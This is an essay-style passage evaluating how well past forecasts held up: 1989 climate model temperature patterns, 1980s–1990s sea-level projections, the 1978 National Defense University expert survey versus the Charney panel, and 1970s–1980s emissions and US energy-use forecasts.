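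In *Assessing temperature pattern projections made in 1989*, Stouffer and Manabe (2017) checked the experiment against measurements by comparing average temperatures in 1991–2015, entirely after the forecast, with those in 1961–1990. Warming was concentrated in the Northern Hemisphere and over its continents, as in the model. The Southern Ocean had warmed little or not at all, though they would need a longer record to be sure this trend would last. According to The Independent, they had not expected such a close match.

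The 1989 model correctly projected that the Southern Ocean would lag behind the rest of the world in warming. However, it showed the ocean's surface warming slowly, and the surface has cooled slightly since 1979. Newer models rarely reproduce this cooling either.

### Why four patterns are stronger evidence than one curve

A model can get average temperature right because two errors cancel, as in Mitchell's 1970 projection, where the forcing was too low and the response too strong. Such errors can't easily produce the right pattern of temperature change. A model that is too sensitive exaggerates warming across the surface, but it doesn't turn cooling in the stratosphere into warming or make the sea warm faster than the land. Each of the four patterns depends on different physics: infrared emission from thin air, reflection from snow and ice, evaporation, and the circulation of the deep ocean.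 Getting all four right by luck would therefore take several unrelated errors that each happened to give the right result.

Wrong emissions forecasts also affect the predicted patterns much less than they affect predicted average temperature. Nobody knew in 1975 how much coal the world would burn, but the Arctic would warm faster than the tropics whether CO2 rose quickly or slowly.

Someone who knew nothing about climate and had an even chance of guessing each of the four patterns correctly would have a 1 in 16 chance of guessing them all. This rough figure overstates the evidence for the models because the four predictions are not fully independent. All came from one laboratory, whose later models grew out of its earlier ones, and most of the world's land is in the same hemisphere as the Arctic. If two of the four count as one, the chance is 1 in 8. Writers who look back also tend to pick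 the predictions that came true. Still, the cooling of the stratosphere was a specific and unexpected result that modellers published long before anyone could measure it, and they could not have tuned their models to produce it.

### Where models and measurements disagree

Simpson and colleagues reviewed research on 27 climate trends. For ten, most models reproduced both the direction and the size of the trend. These include the rise in global humidity, more intense downpours worldwide and more frequent marine heatwaves. For seven, the models had the right direction but the wrong size or, possibly, the wrong reasons. For six, the models did not match the measurements, and the remaining four were too uncertain to judge.

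Nearly all of this evidence comes from hindcasts, in which modellers ran models from the last 15 years or so over past decades, using the best estimates of what had caused the climate to change. The mismatches below are therefore failures of modern models, not of forecasts from the 1980s, which were too coarse to give much information about most regions.

The most serious mismatch is in the tropical Pacific, where the water is warmer in the west than in the east. In most models, greenhouse gases warm the east faster, so the contrast shrinks, but the measured contrast has grown since 1979. Of 495 simulations, only one showed the contrast growing as much as the central estimate from measurements, and only 20 reached even the low end of the measured range. Natural variability is large in this part of the ocean, but so few simulations match the measurements that it is unlikely to be the whole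 explanation. Simulations in which the eastern Pacific warms more also tend to warm more globally, so this error probably contributes to the excess warming in the newest models.

Models also get humidity wrong in dry regions. Warm air can hold about 7 percent more water vapour for each degree of warming, and in models, air near the ground in dry regions gains moisture at close to that rate. Measurements show no increase there on average. Air that warms without gaining moisture has a lower relative humidity, so Manabe and Wetherald's assumption of fixed relative humidity does not hold in the places where drying matters most to farmers.

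The models' record on sea ice is mixed. Arctic ice has declined, as in the models, but Rosenblum and Eisenman found that among models from about 2011, only simulations that warmed the planet too fast lost ice as quickly as the real Arctic did. Around Antarctica, models simulated shrinking ice, but the measured area grew slowly for decades before contracting suddenly in recent years. Simpson and colleagues describe growing evidence that the errors in the Southern Ocean and the tropical Pacific are connected. When modellers artificially cool the Southern Ocean in simulations, the tropical Pacific cools too.

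Some apparent failures of the models turned out to be problems with the observations. Researchers reported that severe winter cold was becoming more common in the Northern Hemisphere, contrary to the models. Blackport and colleagues later showed that the increase came from changes in which places had data, and that cold extremes had declined. Simpson and colleagues point out that a discrepancy is probably easier to publish than a success, and that researchers who test enough variables and regions will find some mismatches by chance.

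### Why skill falls from the globe to the region

Natural ups and downs partly cancel in a global average. Winds that carry heat from one region to another change the temperature of both but hardly change the average. Suppose that chance alone shifts the 30-year trend in each of ten regions by about 0.2°C per decade, and that the regions vary independently. The average of all ten then shifts by only 0.2 / √10, or about 0.06°C per decade. If the planet is warming by 0.2°C per decade, that warming is about three times as large as the chance shift in the global average, but only equal to the chance shift in a single region. Real regions are not independent, so these numbers are only an illustration.

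Regional forecasts are also harder because they depend on more of the model. The global average depends mainly on how much energy the planet takes in and gives off, whereas the climate of western Europe also depends on where the winds blow. Several of the failures that Simpson and colleagues list involve winds, including summer weather patterns over Greenland and the winter jet stream over the North Atlantic, which has strengthened more than it did in models. Models did reproduce a southward shift of the winds around Antarctica as the ozone layer thinned, and a pause in that shift as the layer began to recover.

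A model can get the global average temperature right because its regional errors cancel out. Deser, Guo and Lehner (2017) studied the slowdown in global warming in the early 2000s and concluded that a model that simulates the global slowdown realistically may still be wrong about where temperatures rose and fell.

But regional projections don't always fail. Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* found agreement over 96 percent of the ocean's area once statistical filtering had removed most of the natural variability. Agreement meant falling within a 90 percent confidence interval, which is easy when the interval is wide. Recent projections can also be tested over only a short period. *Reconciling global mean and regional sea level change in projections and observations* (Wang, Church and colleagues, 2021) could compare two sets of IPCC projections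 with tide gauges only for 2007 to 2018.

### How far apart were the sea-level projections of the 1980s?

Global sea level rises mainly because seawater expands as it warms and because ice on land melts or slides into the ocean, so a forecaster has to project the warming first and then how the water and ice will respond. *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (Garner, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) compiles 74 studies that made such projections. The table shows their ranges for about 2100. The figures are not strictly comparable, because researchers defined their high and low cases differently and the IPCC's 2013 range covers only the middle two-thirds of the probability.

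| Source | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Studies, 1982–1989 | −1.0 m | 3.1 m |
| IPCC 1990 | 0.31 m | 1.1 m |
| Studies, 1991–1995 | −0.26 m | 1.13 m |
| IPCC 1996 | 0.13 m | 0.94 m |
| Studies, 1996–2001 | 0.07 m | 2.9 m |
| IPCC 2001 | 0.09 m | 0.88 m |
| IPCC 2007 | 0.18 m | 0.59 m |
| IPCC 2013 | 0.26 m | 0.82 m |
| Studies, 2013–2018 | 0.16 m | 2.54 m |

Some of the spread in 1980s projections of sea level rise came from different assumptions about emissions. The lowest projection assumed drastic cuts and a climate that responds weakly to CO2, while the highest assumed 4°C of warming for a doubling of CO2. Most estimates were less extreme, and the US Environmental Protection Agency told Congress in *The Potential Effects of Global Climate Change on the United States* that recent ones generally fell between 50 and 200 centimetres.

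The EPA itself had sponsored one of the earliest attempts. In *Estimates of Future Sea Level Rise*, Hoffman combined low and high values for each factor, from economic growth to the rate at which the ocean absorbs heat, into scenarios running from 1980 to 2100. The sea rose 56 centimetres by 2100 in his conservative scenario and 345 centimetres in his high one. He thought both unlikely and expected a rise of between 144 and 216 centimetres.

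Hoffman's conservative scenario for sea level rise has been the closest so far. *Improved closure of the global mean sea level budget from observational advances*, published in 2026, reports that satellites measured an average rise of 3.41 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2023, with the rate increasing by 0.83 millimetres a year each decade. If that acceleration continued, the sea would rise by about 24 centimetres between 2000 and 2050, compared with 19 in Hoffman's conservative scenario and 100 in his high one. The same extrapolation gives about 70 centimetres for the whole century, roughly half of the lowest rise he thought likely.

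### Why ice sheets were so hard to forecast

Hoffman had no model of how ice sheets would respond to warming, so he extrapolated from the previous century. Sea level had risen 10 to 15 centimetres, and thermal expansion explained about 5 of those. Ice had presumably supplied the other 5 to 10, so he assumed it would keep adding one or two centimetres for every centimetre of expansion. He admitted this approach had "a weak physical basis".

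Hoffman's assumed ratio of ice loss to thermal expansion has held up surprisingly well. From 1993 to 2023, expansion caused 43 percent of sea-level rise, while glaciers and ice sheets caused 49 percent, or 1.14 centimetres of rise from ice for each centimetre from expansion. His low assumption was therefore nearly right, and most of his overestimate must have come from projecting too much thermal expansion. All his scenarios had CFC emissions growing until 2020, for example, which the Montreal Protocol prevented. But as he recognised, a ratio that works while ice sheets lose ice gradually could fail badly if one began to collapse.

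The West Antarctic ice sheet is the main worry. Much of it rests on ground below sea level, and in places the seabed or rock holds it back. Warm ocean water can melt the ice from below, free it from these points and let it flow faster into the sea. Hoffman cited evidence that the sheet had disappeared about 120,000 years ago and raised the sea by 5 to 6 metres. Two glaciologists had estimated it would take at least 200 or 500 years to collapse, but neither had said how much ice it would lose in the meantime. Nobody had published an estimate for Greenland or East Antarctica.

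Researchers were not sure whether Antarctica was gaining or losing ice, because warmer air also carries more snow to the poles. In the early 1990s, a US National Academies report estimated that West Antarctica was lowering sea level by 0.6 millimetres a year, plus or minus 0.6.

The IPCC at first assumed that the big ice sheets would stay stable through the twenty-first century. Its 2007 range was the narrowest mainly because it left out possible faster ice flow from Greenland and West Antarctica, which its scientists did not know how to calculate. Garner and colleagues suggest that the narrowing was premature, since researchers soon observed the ice sheets losing ice faster and the range widened again. They also argue that the IPCC tends to be cautious because large groups have to agree on its estimates and because it has focused on the likely range and neglected rare but severe outcomes.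 *The Risk of Sea Level Rise* described the same problem in the 1990s. It said that early assessments had probably overstated the risk from West Antarctica, and that later ones may have understated it by not mentioning it.

### The IPCC's projection from the 1990s

In 2025 the geologist Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues published a commentary in *Earth's Future* that compared an IPCC sea-level projection from the mid-1990s with three decades of satellite measurements. The projection put the most likely rise over 30 years at almost 8 centimetres, and the sea rose 9, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. The projection's skill score is about 0.89 relative to a forecast of no change.

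Sea level was a good test of the science because future emissions hardly affected it. Warrick, Le Provost and colleagues had explained in the *IPCC Second Scientific Assessment* that the oceans and ice were still responding to past forcing, so the choice of emissions scenario made little difference for the first half of the twenty-first century.

But the IPCC's projection underestimated the contribution from ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres. Greenland and Antarctica together supplied 30 percent of the measured rise, or about 3 centimetres, so the projection had included at most about a third of that. Because the projected total was only about 1 centimetre too low, the projection must also have overestimated other contributions by roughly 1 centimetre, which partly cancelled the error. The errors cancelled less if the sea rose at the 3.41 millimetres a year reported in the 2026 study.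 That rate gives a rise of about 10.2 centimetres over 30 years, which lowers the skill score to about 0.78. The projected total is still fairly close, but the ice sheets then account for nearly the whole shortfall.

Tulane University attributes the error to two things scientists did not foresee. In the 1990s they knew little about how warm ocean water could destabilise parts of the Antarctic ice sheet from below, and ice has flowed from Greenland into the sea faster than they expected.

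An error of 2 centimetres mattered little over 30 years, but ice sheets could cause most of the sea-level rise over a century. Garner and colleagues compared recent studies that gave full probability ranges and found that the high-end estimates ran from 0.21 to 0.48 metres for 2050 and from 0.53 to 2.43 metres for 2100.

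## How well did panels and surveys of experts do?

In the late 1970s the National Defense University (NDU), a US military college in Washington, asked climate experts how much the temperature would change by 2000. On average, they expected about 0.1°C of warming, roughly a fifth of what thermometers in the Northern Hemisphere later recorded. Most forecasters who calculated warming from physics in the same years came much closer. The Charney panel of 1979 also relied on expert judgement, but it estimated the climate's sensitivity rather than the temperature in a particular year, and later research has supported its range.

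### How the 1978 survey worked

Droughts in the early 1970s ran down the world's grain stocks and raised prices. Some scientists told officials that the planet would cool, and others told them it would warm. In the mid-1970s CIA analysts wrote that leading climatologists increasingly agreed on a cooling trend. The National Defense University began its climate study in 1976 with the US Department of Agriculture and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The organisers argued that policymakers could not wait for a reliable theory of climate and so had to use expert opinion. They published the results in February 1978 as *Climate change to the year 2000*.

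Stewart and Glantz's *Expert Judgment and Climate Forecasting* (1985), a critique by two researchers at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, gives the fullest account of the method. The organisers mailed a questionnaire to 28 experts chosen for competence and diversity of views. Twenty-four replied, 21 of them with numbers, and 19 answered the main question about temperature. The National Defense University's *Crop Yields and Climate Change to the Year 2000* (1980) lists the 24. Among them were Broecker, Schneider and J. Murray Mitchell, who had all published work on greenhouse warming, and Reid Bryson, who expected dust to cool the planet.

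The main question showed a graph of average temperature since the 1880s for the area between the equator and 80°N. Each expert extended it to 2000 with three lines:

1. a low path, with only one chance in ten that the temperature would be lower
2. a middle path, with an even chance of higher or lower
3. a high path, with only one chance in ten that the temperature would be higher

The organisers joined each expert's three values for 2000 with straight lines to make a full probability curve. They weighted each curve by the expert's rating, which averaged his own assessment of his expertise with his peers' assessment of it. They then added the weighted curves together and divided the result into five bands.

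| Outcome by 2000 | Change from the 1965–69 average | Probability | Experts in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cooling | 0.3 to 1.2°C colder | 0.10 | 1 |
| Moderate cooling | 0.05 to 0.3°C colder | 0.25 | 3 |
| Same as the last 30 years | 0.05°C colder to 0.25°C warmer | 0.30 | 10 |
| Moderate warming | 0.25 to 0.6°C warmer | 0.25 | 4 |
| Large warming | 0.6 to 1.8°C warmer | 0.10 | 1 |

The organisers placed the edges of the bands to make the probabilities symmetric, so the experts' opinions are reflected in where the edges fell, not in the symmetry. If the probability is spread evenly within each band, the combined curve gives a 40 percent chance of cooling and has its midpoint at 0.1°C of warming.

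### What the temperature did

NASA's tables have no column for 0 to 80°N, but the Northern Hemisphere is a close substitute because only 1.5 percent of its area lies north of 80°. The hemisphere was roughly 0.55°C warmer in 2000 than in 1965–69, according to the record described in NASA GISS's *GISS Surface Temperature Analysis (GISTEMP v4)*. The whole planet was about 0.45°C warmer, according to the NASA table in Schmidt, Ruedy and colleagues' *Global annual temperature anomalies*. Both figures fall in the moderate warming band, which had a probability of 0.25.

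The forecast gave the right band one chance in four, but the warming was near the top of that band. On the combined curve, warming of at least 0.55°C had about one chance in seven. The year 2000 was also slightly cool because of La Niña. The experts were asked for the general course of temperature, so a five-year average around 2000 is arguably a fairer comparison. That average shows a little over 0.6°C of warming, just inside the large warming band, which had a probability of 0.10.

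Stewart and Glantz put the mean of the combined curve at 0.11°C. With actual warming of 0.55°C, the skill score against a forecast of no change is

1 − (0.55 − 0.11) / 0.55 = 0.20

That is about the same as Rasool and Schneider's 0.19, the worst score of any published projection from the 1970s.

### Was the critique right?

Stewart and Glantz wrote their critique 15 years before anyone could check the survey. They predicted that its method would make the combined curve too narrow and pull its centre towards zero. The centre was much too close to zero, but it is harder to tell whether the curve was also too narrow, because there is only one outcome to check it against.

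One proposed explanation was anchoring, people's tendency to start from a number in front of them and adjust it too little. Every expert began drawing at the end of the printed record, and more than half ended up in the group that expected roughly no change. Each expert also drew the low path first, which could have lowered the other two. The error was in the direction that anchoring predicts, but this does not prove that anchoring was the cause, because an expert who believed that natural cooling would cancel greenhouse warming would have drawn the same lines.

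Stewart and Glantz also suspected that the graph's vertical scale, which covered only one degree, from −0.2 to 0.8°C, influenced the answers. At least one expert must have drawn past the scale, because the highest band extends to 1.8°C of warming. But the printed range may have discouraged more cautious experts from drawing steep lines.

The organisers gave no instructions or training on how to express uncertainty as a probability. Psychologists have found that people asked for ranges usually make them too narrow, and that this gets worse when the question fixes the probabilities and the expert supplies the values, as in the NDU's method. Question format also affects surveys of AI researchers. The NDU's straight-line curves narrowed the ranges further by cutting off the extremes. In one example, the curve gave no chance to a change outside the range of 0 to 0.5°C, which ruled out the northern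 warming that occurred.

The combined curve put 80 percent of its probability in a wide range, from 0.3°C of cooling to 0.6°C of warming, and the outcome fell close to the upper edge. But much of that width came from disagreement among the experts rather than each expert's own uncertainty, so checking whether individual experts were overconfident would require their separate answers. The NDU never published them, and one of the organisers indicated that the raw data had been destroyed.

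The expertise ratings were weak evidence of who would be right. The experts' ratings of themselves correlated with their peers' ratings at only 0.52, so the two shared about a quarter of their variation. Stewart and Glantz recombined the five groups with different weights and found that the number of experts in each group affected the result much more than the ratings did. Even when they gave the two warming groups four times the weight of the others, the mean rose only from 0.11 to 0.29°C. They called this shift slight, though it would have raised the skill score from 0.20 to 0.53. It would still have missed nearly half of the warming, and it depends on knowing in advance which experts to favour.

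Their main objection was to averaging at all. Averaging improves a forecast when people's errors are independent, because high and low errors partly cancel, but it does not remove an error that most people share. At least 14 of the 19 experts were in groups that expected less warming than occurred, so the average was also too low. Averaging also hid how much the experts disagreed. The ranges of the large cooling and large warming groups did not overlap, yet the combined curve looked like the view of a moderately uncertain panel. If the NDU had published the separate groups' forecasts with their reasons, officials could have seen that five experts expected at least 0.25°C of warming and asked why.

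### Did the survey reflect the scientific literature?

Peterson and colleagues searched the archives of *Nature*, the American Meteorological Society and the journal library JSTOR for papers from 1965 to 1979 on climate change over decades to a century, and followed up the references. They found seven papers that pointed to cooling, 44 that pointed to warming, and 20 that were neutral. By 1983, the warming papers had received 2,043 citations and the cooling papers 325.

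The count includes papers that appeared after the survey, but leaving those out changes little. The listed papers published by the end of 1976 include six on cooling, 24 on warming and 12 that were neutral, so warming papers outnumbered cooling papers by four to one when the experts received the questionnaire. On the experts' combined curve, the two cooling bands and the two warming bands had equal probabilities.

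There were good reasons for some of this difference. An expert forecasting temperatures in 2000 had to consider dust, volcanoes, natural cycles and the fall in recorded temperatures since 1940, which a paper calculating the warming from a doubling of CO2 could leave out. The NDU also picked its panel for variety rather than to represent climate scientists, so the survey is poor evidence of what scientists as a whole believed.

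Stewart and Glantz thought one could argue that the prevailing view in the early 1970s was that an ice age was coming. The paper count does not support this either, with ten papers on warming and four on cooling by the end of 1973. The impression came largely from the press, which was reporting on cold winters. In 1975 *Newsweek* published "The cooling world", while *The New York Times* printed one headline suggesting that major cooling might be ahead and another reporting a warming trend.

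Selective quotation later strengthened the myth. In 2003 the former US energy secretary James Schlesinger quoted the National Science Board's 1972 statement that the present time of high temperatures should be drawing to an end. He left out the board's estimate that the next ice age was some 20,000 years away, and its next sentence, that human interference had possibly already put the climate on a different path.

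### How the message reached policymakers

In 1978 the organisers concluded that the chance of catastrophic climate change by 2000 was small. They then gave the five outcomes to a panel of agricultural scientists, who estimated the effects on 15 combinations of crop and country, and finally to a group of economists. Johnson (1983) reported the economists' stage in *The World Grain Economy and Climate Change to the Year 2000*, concluding that the United States could plan its role in the world's food supply "without great concern" that the climate would upset its calculations before the end of the century.

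By then the survey had circulated widely. At the World Climate Conference in Geneva in 1979, it was one of the few documents that participants could get in large numbers. It also supplied much of the climate section of *The Global 2000 Report to the President*. President Carter ordered that report in May 1977 and expected it to take a year, but it did not appear until July 1980, according to Resources' *Entering the Twenty-First Century*. The State Department sent more than 5,000 copies of the report to other governments, and publishers translated it into German and Spanish. Policy groups in the Reagan administration also used the survey.

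The conclusion about food did not depend on an accurate temperature forecast. Johnson's economists estimated that moderate warming would change world grain production by less than 0.2 percent, so they would have given the same advice if they had known how temperatures would change. Johnson also warned clearly that the conclusion rested on judgement and limited evidence and "could be wrong", and that it did not extend to greenhouse warming in the next century, which scientists were by then more worried about. These warnings were easy to leave out when later reports repeated the result, and the short horizon made a slow, accumulating change look unimportant.

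### Why the Charney panel did better

Jule Charney's group met in July 1979, a year before *Global 2000* appeared. At least one scientist, Robert Dickinson of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, took part in both exercises, so a difference in expert quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The NDU asked each expert to work alone and combine every influence on temperature into one line on a graph, without showing any working. Charney's group estimated only how much the planet would eventually warm if CO2 doubled. It also used judgement to reach its range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, but it started from physical models and published its reasoning, so other scientists could correct any step.

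Their range implies a rough forecast for the survey's period. The rise in CO2 between the late 1960s and 2000 produced about a fifth of the forcing from a doubling, so a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C per doubling gives 0.3 to 0.9°C of eventual warming. Less than that would have appeared by 2000 because the ocean warms slowly, but other greenhouse gases would have added to it. The whole range is warming, and even its lower end is inside the band that occurred. This calculation uses the actual CO2 level in 2000, which nobody knew in 1979, but most forecasters of the 1970s expected CO2 to rise at least that fast.

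In the report's foreword, the meteorologist Verner Suomi warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". In a projection for general readers, Barbat (1979), in *CO2 Newsletter, Vol. 1, no. 2*, used 3°C of warming for a doubling of CO2, the middle of the Charney range.

The range barely changed for four decades. The IPCC used 1.5 to 4.5°C in its first three reports, raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 and returned it to 1.5°C in 2013. In 2021 it narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. The new range is half as wide as Charney's, lies entirely inside it and has the same central figure. It is based on several kinds of evidence combined, not on a simple comparison with thermometer records.

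### A better result from a later survey

Averaging expert opinion sometimes works. *Scientists' Agreement and Disagreement about Global Climate Change* (Stewart, Mumpower and Reagan-Cirincione, 1992) reports a survey of 118 scientists, mostly North American, conducted through a computer network for ocean and atmospheric researchers. The questionnaire quoted the IPCC's 1990 projection that the world would warm by 0.3°C per decade over the next century, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5, if emissions continued as usual. Respondents gave the probability that this range was right, and those who put it below 90 percent gave their own estimate.

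The average probability was 59 percent. Half of the scientists expected less warming than the IPCC, 8 percent expected more, and none gave cooling as their best estimate. The answers formed three groups, leaving aside three people who may have misunderstood the question.

| Group | Scientists | Average best estimate, per decade | Skill against 0.23°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical of the IPCC range | 13 | 0.06°C | 0.25 |
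| Emphasised uncertainty | 39 | 0.19°C | 0.82 |
| Close to the IPCC | 37 | 0.33°C | 0.56 |

The last column uses NASA's measured trend for 1984 to 2025. The average forecast of all 89 scientists, 0.23°C per decade, matches that trend. Some of this is luck, because the volunteers were not a representative sample and most of the century they were asked about is still to come. Human-caused warming has recently been about 0.27°C per decade, and if that continues, the average forecast will be a little low.

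Here some estimates were too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancelled. The scientists also had advantages over the NDU's panel, because by 1991 the warming was visible in the record and their questionnaire started them from a projection based on physical models instead of the end of a falling temperature graph. Most of those who departed from the IPCC's figure moved in the right direction.

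Expertise was again a poor predictor of accuracy. The scientists' self-reported familiarity with climate research was not significantly related to which group they were in. Everyone in the sceptical group, whose estimate was furthest from the measured trend, said that much of their research was directly about climate change.

Stewart and colleagues combined 43 questions from five surveys taken around 1990 and found that scientists agreed most about broad policy and basic principles. In one of those surveys, 96 percent accepted that adding greenhouse gases would warm the climate. Scientists agreed least about how likely the warming was, what its impacts would be, and whether the evidence showed that it had begun.

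## How well were emissions and energy use forecast?

Charney's group declined to forecast how much fuel the world would burn, and most people who did forecast it in those years were far off. The US government's last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo put the country's energy use in 2000 at almost twice what it turned out to be. Climate projections had some of the same error, since most assumed that CO2 would rise faster than it did, but this made their temperature forecasts only modestly worse over 30 or 40 years.

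### How far off were the carbon dioxide levels?

The worst of the old projections had CO2 rising up to twice as fast as it actually did, and Hausfather and colleagues found overestimates of as much as 40 ppm. Sawyer's projected CO2 was also too high. Broecker's was nearly right until 2000 and then rose too fast.

Nordhaus's CO2 path can be roughly reconstructed from the scores for his 1977 projection. His warming was a third too fast and his model responded 21 percent too strongly, so his forcing grew about 10 percent faster than the real total (1.33 / 1.21 = 1.10). All of his forcing came from CO2, while the real total also included other gases. If causes other than CO2 added 30 to 50 percent to the forcing from CO2, his projection must have put CO2 at roughly 440 to 460 ppm in 2017, compared with a measured 407 ppm.

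Nordhaus did much better in 1983, when he and the economist Gary Yohe put odds on different emissions paths in *Future Paths of Energy and Carbon Dioxide Emissions*. They built a small model of the world economy in which energy users switch fuels as prices change. They gave high, middle and low values to ten uncertain quantities, such as population growth and the cost of extracting fossil fuels. That makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible futures, and they ran a sample of 1,000. They mostly used the spread of published estimates to measure the uncertainty, but widened some of those spreads by almost half because analysts tend to cluster around the current consensus.

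In the average run, emissions grew by about 1.6 percent a year until 2025 and more slowly after that. CO2 reached 600 ppm, which they counted as a doubling, around 2070. They put the chance of a doubling before 2050 at one in four, and before 2035 at one in 20. Charney's group had estimated that CO2 would double around 2030 if fuel use kept growing fast.

The 1981 forecast by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria, has held up so far. Its central path had emissions growing 1.6 percent a year, which would double them in about 44 years. IIASA put emissions at roughly 5 billion tons of carbon a year in 1981, and they are now a little over 10 billion. The forecast can also be checked against CO2 concentrations. IIASA (1981) estimated that about half of the carbon stays in the air, and it takes about 2.13 billion tons of carbon to raise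 CO2 by 1 ppm. On those figures, growth of 1.6 percent a year takes CO2 from 338 ppm in 1980 to about 397 ppm in 2017, which is 10 ppm below the measured level. IIASA's central path was therefore slightly low, while most earlier ones had been too high.

Nordhaus and Yohe attributed their lower figures to slower expected economic growth and to users replacing fossil fuels as prices rose. They also had an advantage over forecasters of the early 1970s, because two oil shocks had already slowed growth in energy use by 1983.

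### How much energy would the United States use in 2000?

A forecast of CO2 usually starts from a forecast of energy use. Forecasts from the 1970s often ended in 2000, so they are easy to check. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared a number of them with actual primary energy use that year, which was 103 exajoules (EJ, a billion billion joules). Primary energy is the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion into electricity.

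| Forecast | US energy use in 2000 | Too high by |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, a research group, 1963 | 141 EJ | 37% |
| Dupree and West for the US government, before the 1973 embargo | 201 EJ | 95% |
| Dupree's revision, 1975 | 172 EJ | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgensen, 1979 | 168 EJ | 63% |

These forecasts were not unusual. A Department of Energy review collected dozens of forecasts from the 1970s, and actual energy use was at the very bottom of their range.

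The skill score used for climate projections works here too. Dupree and West assumed growth of 3.6 percent a year, which implies that they started from about 72 EJ in the early 1970s. The score against a forecast of no change is then

1 − (201 − 103) / (103 − 72) = −2.2

Assuming that US energy use would stay at its 1971 level would have been much closer than either of the later forecasts in the table. A forecast had to be below 134 EJ to beat this "no change" assumption, and both of those forecasts were far above that. Every climate projection from the same decade, including Rasool and Schneider's, beat "no change".

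### Why did the energy forecasters miss?

For decades before 1973, US energy use rose in step with national income, and forecasters assumed that it would continue to do so. The engineer Chauncey Starr extended the straight-line relationship between the two and assumed that the economy would keep growing at its post-war rate. Both assumptions proved wrong. He also extended the trend in the share of energy used to make electricity, which had been growing by 2.6 percent a year. At that rate, the share would have reached 50 percent in 2000 and 100 percent by about 2027. The actual share in 2000 was 33 percent.

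The oil embargo of 1973 and the second price shock in 1979 broke the link between energy use and income. Fuel became expensive, and people and firms found ways to do the same things with less of it. Nobody could fairly blame a forecaster in 1972 for missing the embargo, but the shocks don't explain all of the forecast errors. Hudson and Jorgensen published a forecast six years after the embargo, based on a statistical model of how the economy responds to prices. They assumed that in 2000 oil would cost about $25 a barrel and electricity about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, in 2000 dollars. Both were roughly right, yet their forecast of energy use was more than 60 percent too high.

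Much of that miss was therefore response error. Craig and colleagues cite work by Alan Sanstad and others, who found that forecasts of this type from 1980 match actual energy consumption only if prices are set several times higher than they really were. Sanstad's group argued that the models could not represent technology improving in response to economic conditions. The modellers had estimated how the economy responded to prices in the past, and that response then changed.

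The 1963 Resources for the Future forecast of energy use was almost exactly right for 1980 because its errors cancelled. Energy use grew faster than forecast in the 1960s and more slowly after the 1973 oil embargo. By 2000 the errors no longer cancelled. Broecker's CO2 projection had a similar history.

A few forecasters predicted the slowdown. In the 1970s, analysts at the California Energy Commission noticed that nearly every household in the Sacramento Valley already had an air conditioner. They correctly concluded that demand for electricity to run them could not keep growing as it had. This kind of analysis, which adds up demand from each use of energy, later shaped state and federal efficiency law, and utilities cancelled many planned power plants. The forecasters therefore helped cause some of the slowdown they had predicted.

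The most accurate forecast of U.S. energy use in 2000 came from the energy analyst Amory Lovins, who argued in the 1970s that the country could live well on much less energy. His total was almost exactly right, but parts of the projection behind it were wrong. He expected no nuclear power and a large share from renewables, which supplied only 7 percent. He also projected that total use would be falling by the end of the century, but it grew by 1.7 percent a year in the 1990s. Lovins was describing a path he thought possible and desirable, so the match is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it looks.

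Experts at the time disagreed about the quality of Lovins's work. In a survey, nearly 200 energy specialists graded major studies from A to E on analytical quality. Those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins an E, while those who favoured conservation gave him an A−. As with the climate surveys, expert opinion was a poor guide to which forecast would prove right.

Some forecasts also had a purpose besides accuracy. According to Craig and colleagues, the Atomic Energy Commission forecast fast-growing electricity demand in 1962 in order to sell nuclear plants. High demand forecasts and optimistic cost estimates led planners to expect far more nuclear plants than the country needed, and by the 1980s new orders had stopped.

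### *Energy in a Finite World*

IIASA published *Energy in a Finite World* in 1981 after seven years of work by more than 140 scientists. The team divided the world into seven regions and used linked computer models to produce high and low scenarios for energy use up to 2030.

Bill Keepin came to IIASA in 1981 to study these models. In his working paper *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (1983), he argued that they contributed almost nothing, because their outputs were nearly the same as the assumptions the team had fed in. He could reproduce the results closely with a hand calculator and some of the study's key inputs. He also found that the results were fragile. Fast breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they use, supplied a large share of future energy in the scenarios only because the team had assumed they would be 2 percent cheaper than the alternative,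 starting 25 years in the future. One widely publicised conclusion implied that the world had to build a nuclear plant every few days for half a century.

Keepin's *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984) brought the criticism to a wider audience, and Brian Wynne published a companion critique of the institution behind the study. Keepin and Wynne concluded that the scenarios were biased because they were the opinions of the modelling team and its leader.

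That team had meant there to be an even chance that the world's actual energy use would fall between its low and high scenarios. Schrattenholzer (1993), a member of the team, found in *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* that actual use up to 1990 had stayed close to the low scenario. For later years, he compared the scenarios with the newest forecasts from a regular poll of energy analysts. The poll's forecast for 2020 was 12.7 billion tons of oil equivalent, compared with 13.4 billion in the low scenario and 19.9 billion in the high one.

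Schrattenholzer checked whether the forecast was accurate, whereas Keepin checked whether the models contributed to it. A forecast can be right even if its models contribute nothing, and the low scenario's total was a reasonable judgement. But its biggest miss was nuclear power, where its figure was at least three times the poll's for 2020. Years before anyone could measure that error, Keepin had found that the nuclear results depended on a tiny difference in cost.

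Critics of the study did not necessarily forecast better. Schrattenholzer points out that most offered no figures of their own. José Goldemberg and colleagues did in a 1988 book, which put global energy use in 2020 at 7.9 billion tons of oil equivalent, a level the world had already passed by 1990. Like Lovins, they were describing a future they wanted, in which the world used energy much more efficiently.

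### Have later forecasts been better?

The US Energy Information Administration publishes a long-range energy forecast almost every year. *Nobody knows the future of energy* (Dessler, 2026) compares its electricity forecasts since 2008 with what happened. In 2008 the agency expected coal-fired generation to grow, but it began to fall immediately. The agency did not forecast a long-term decline until 2023, after 15 years of decline. It also failed to foresee how much gas power would grow once fracking made gas cheap, and its forecasts for wind and solar before 2015 were very poor.

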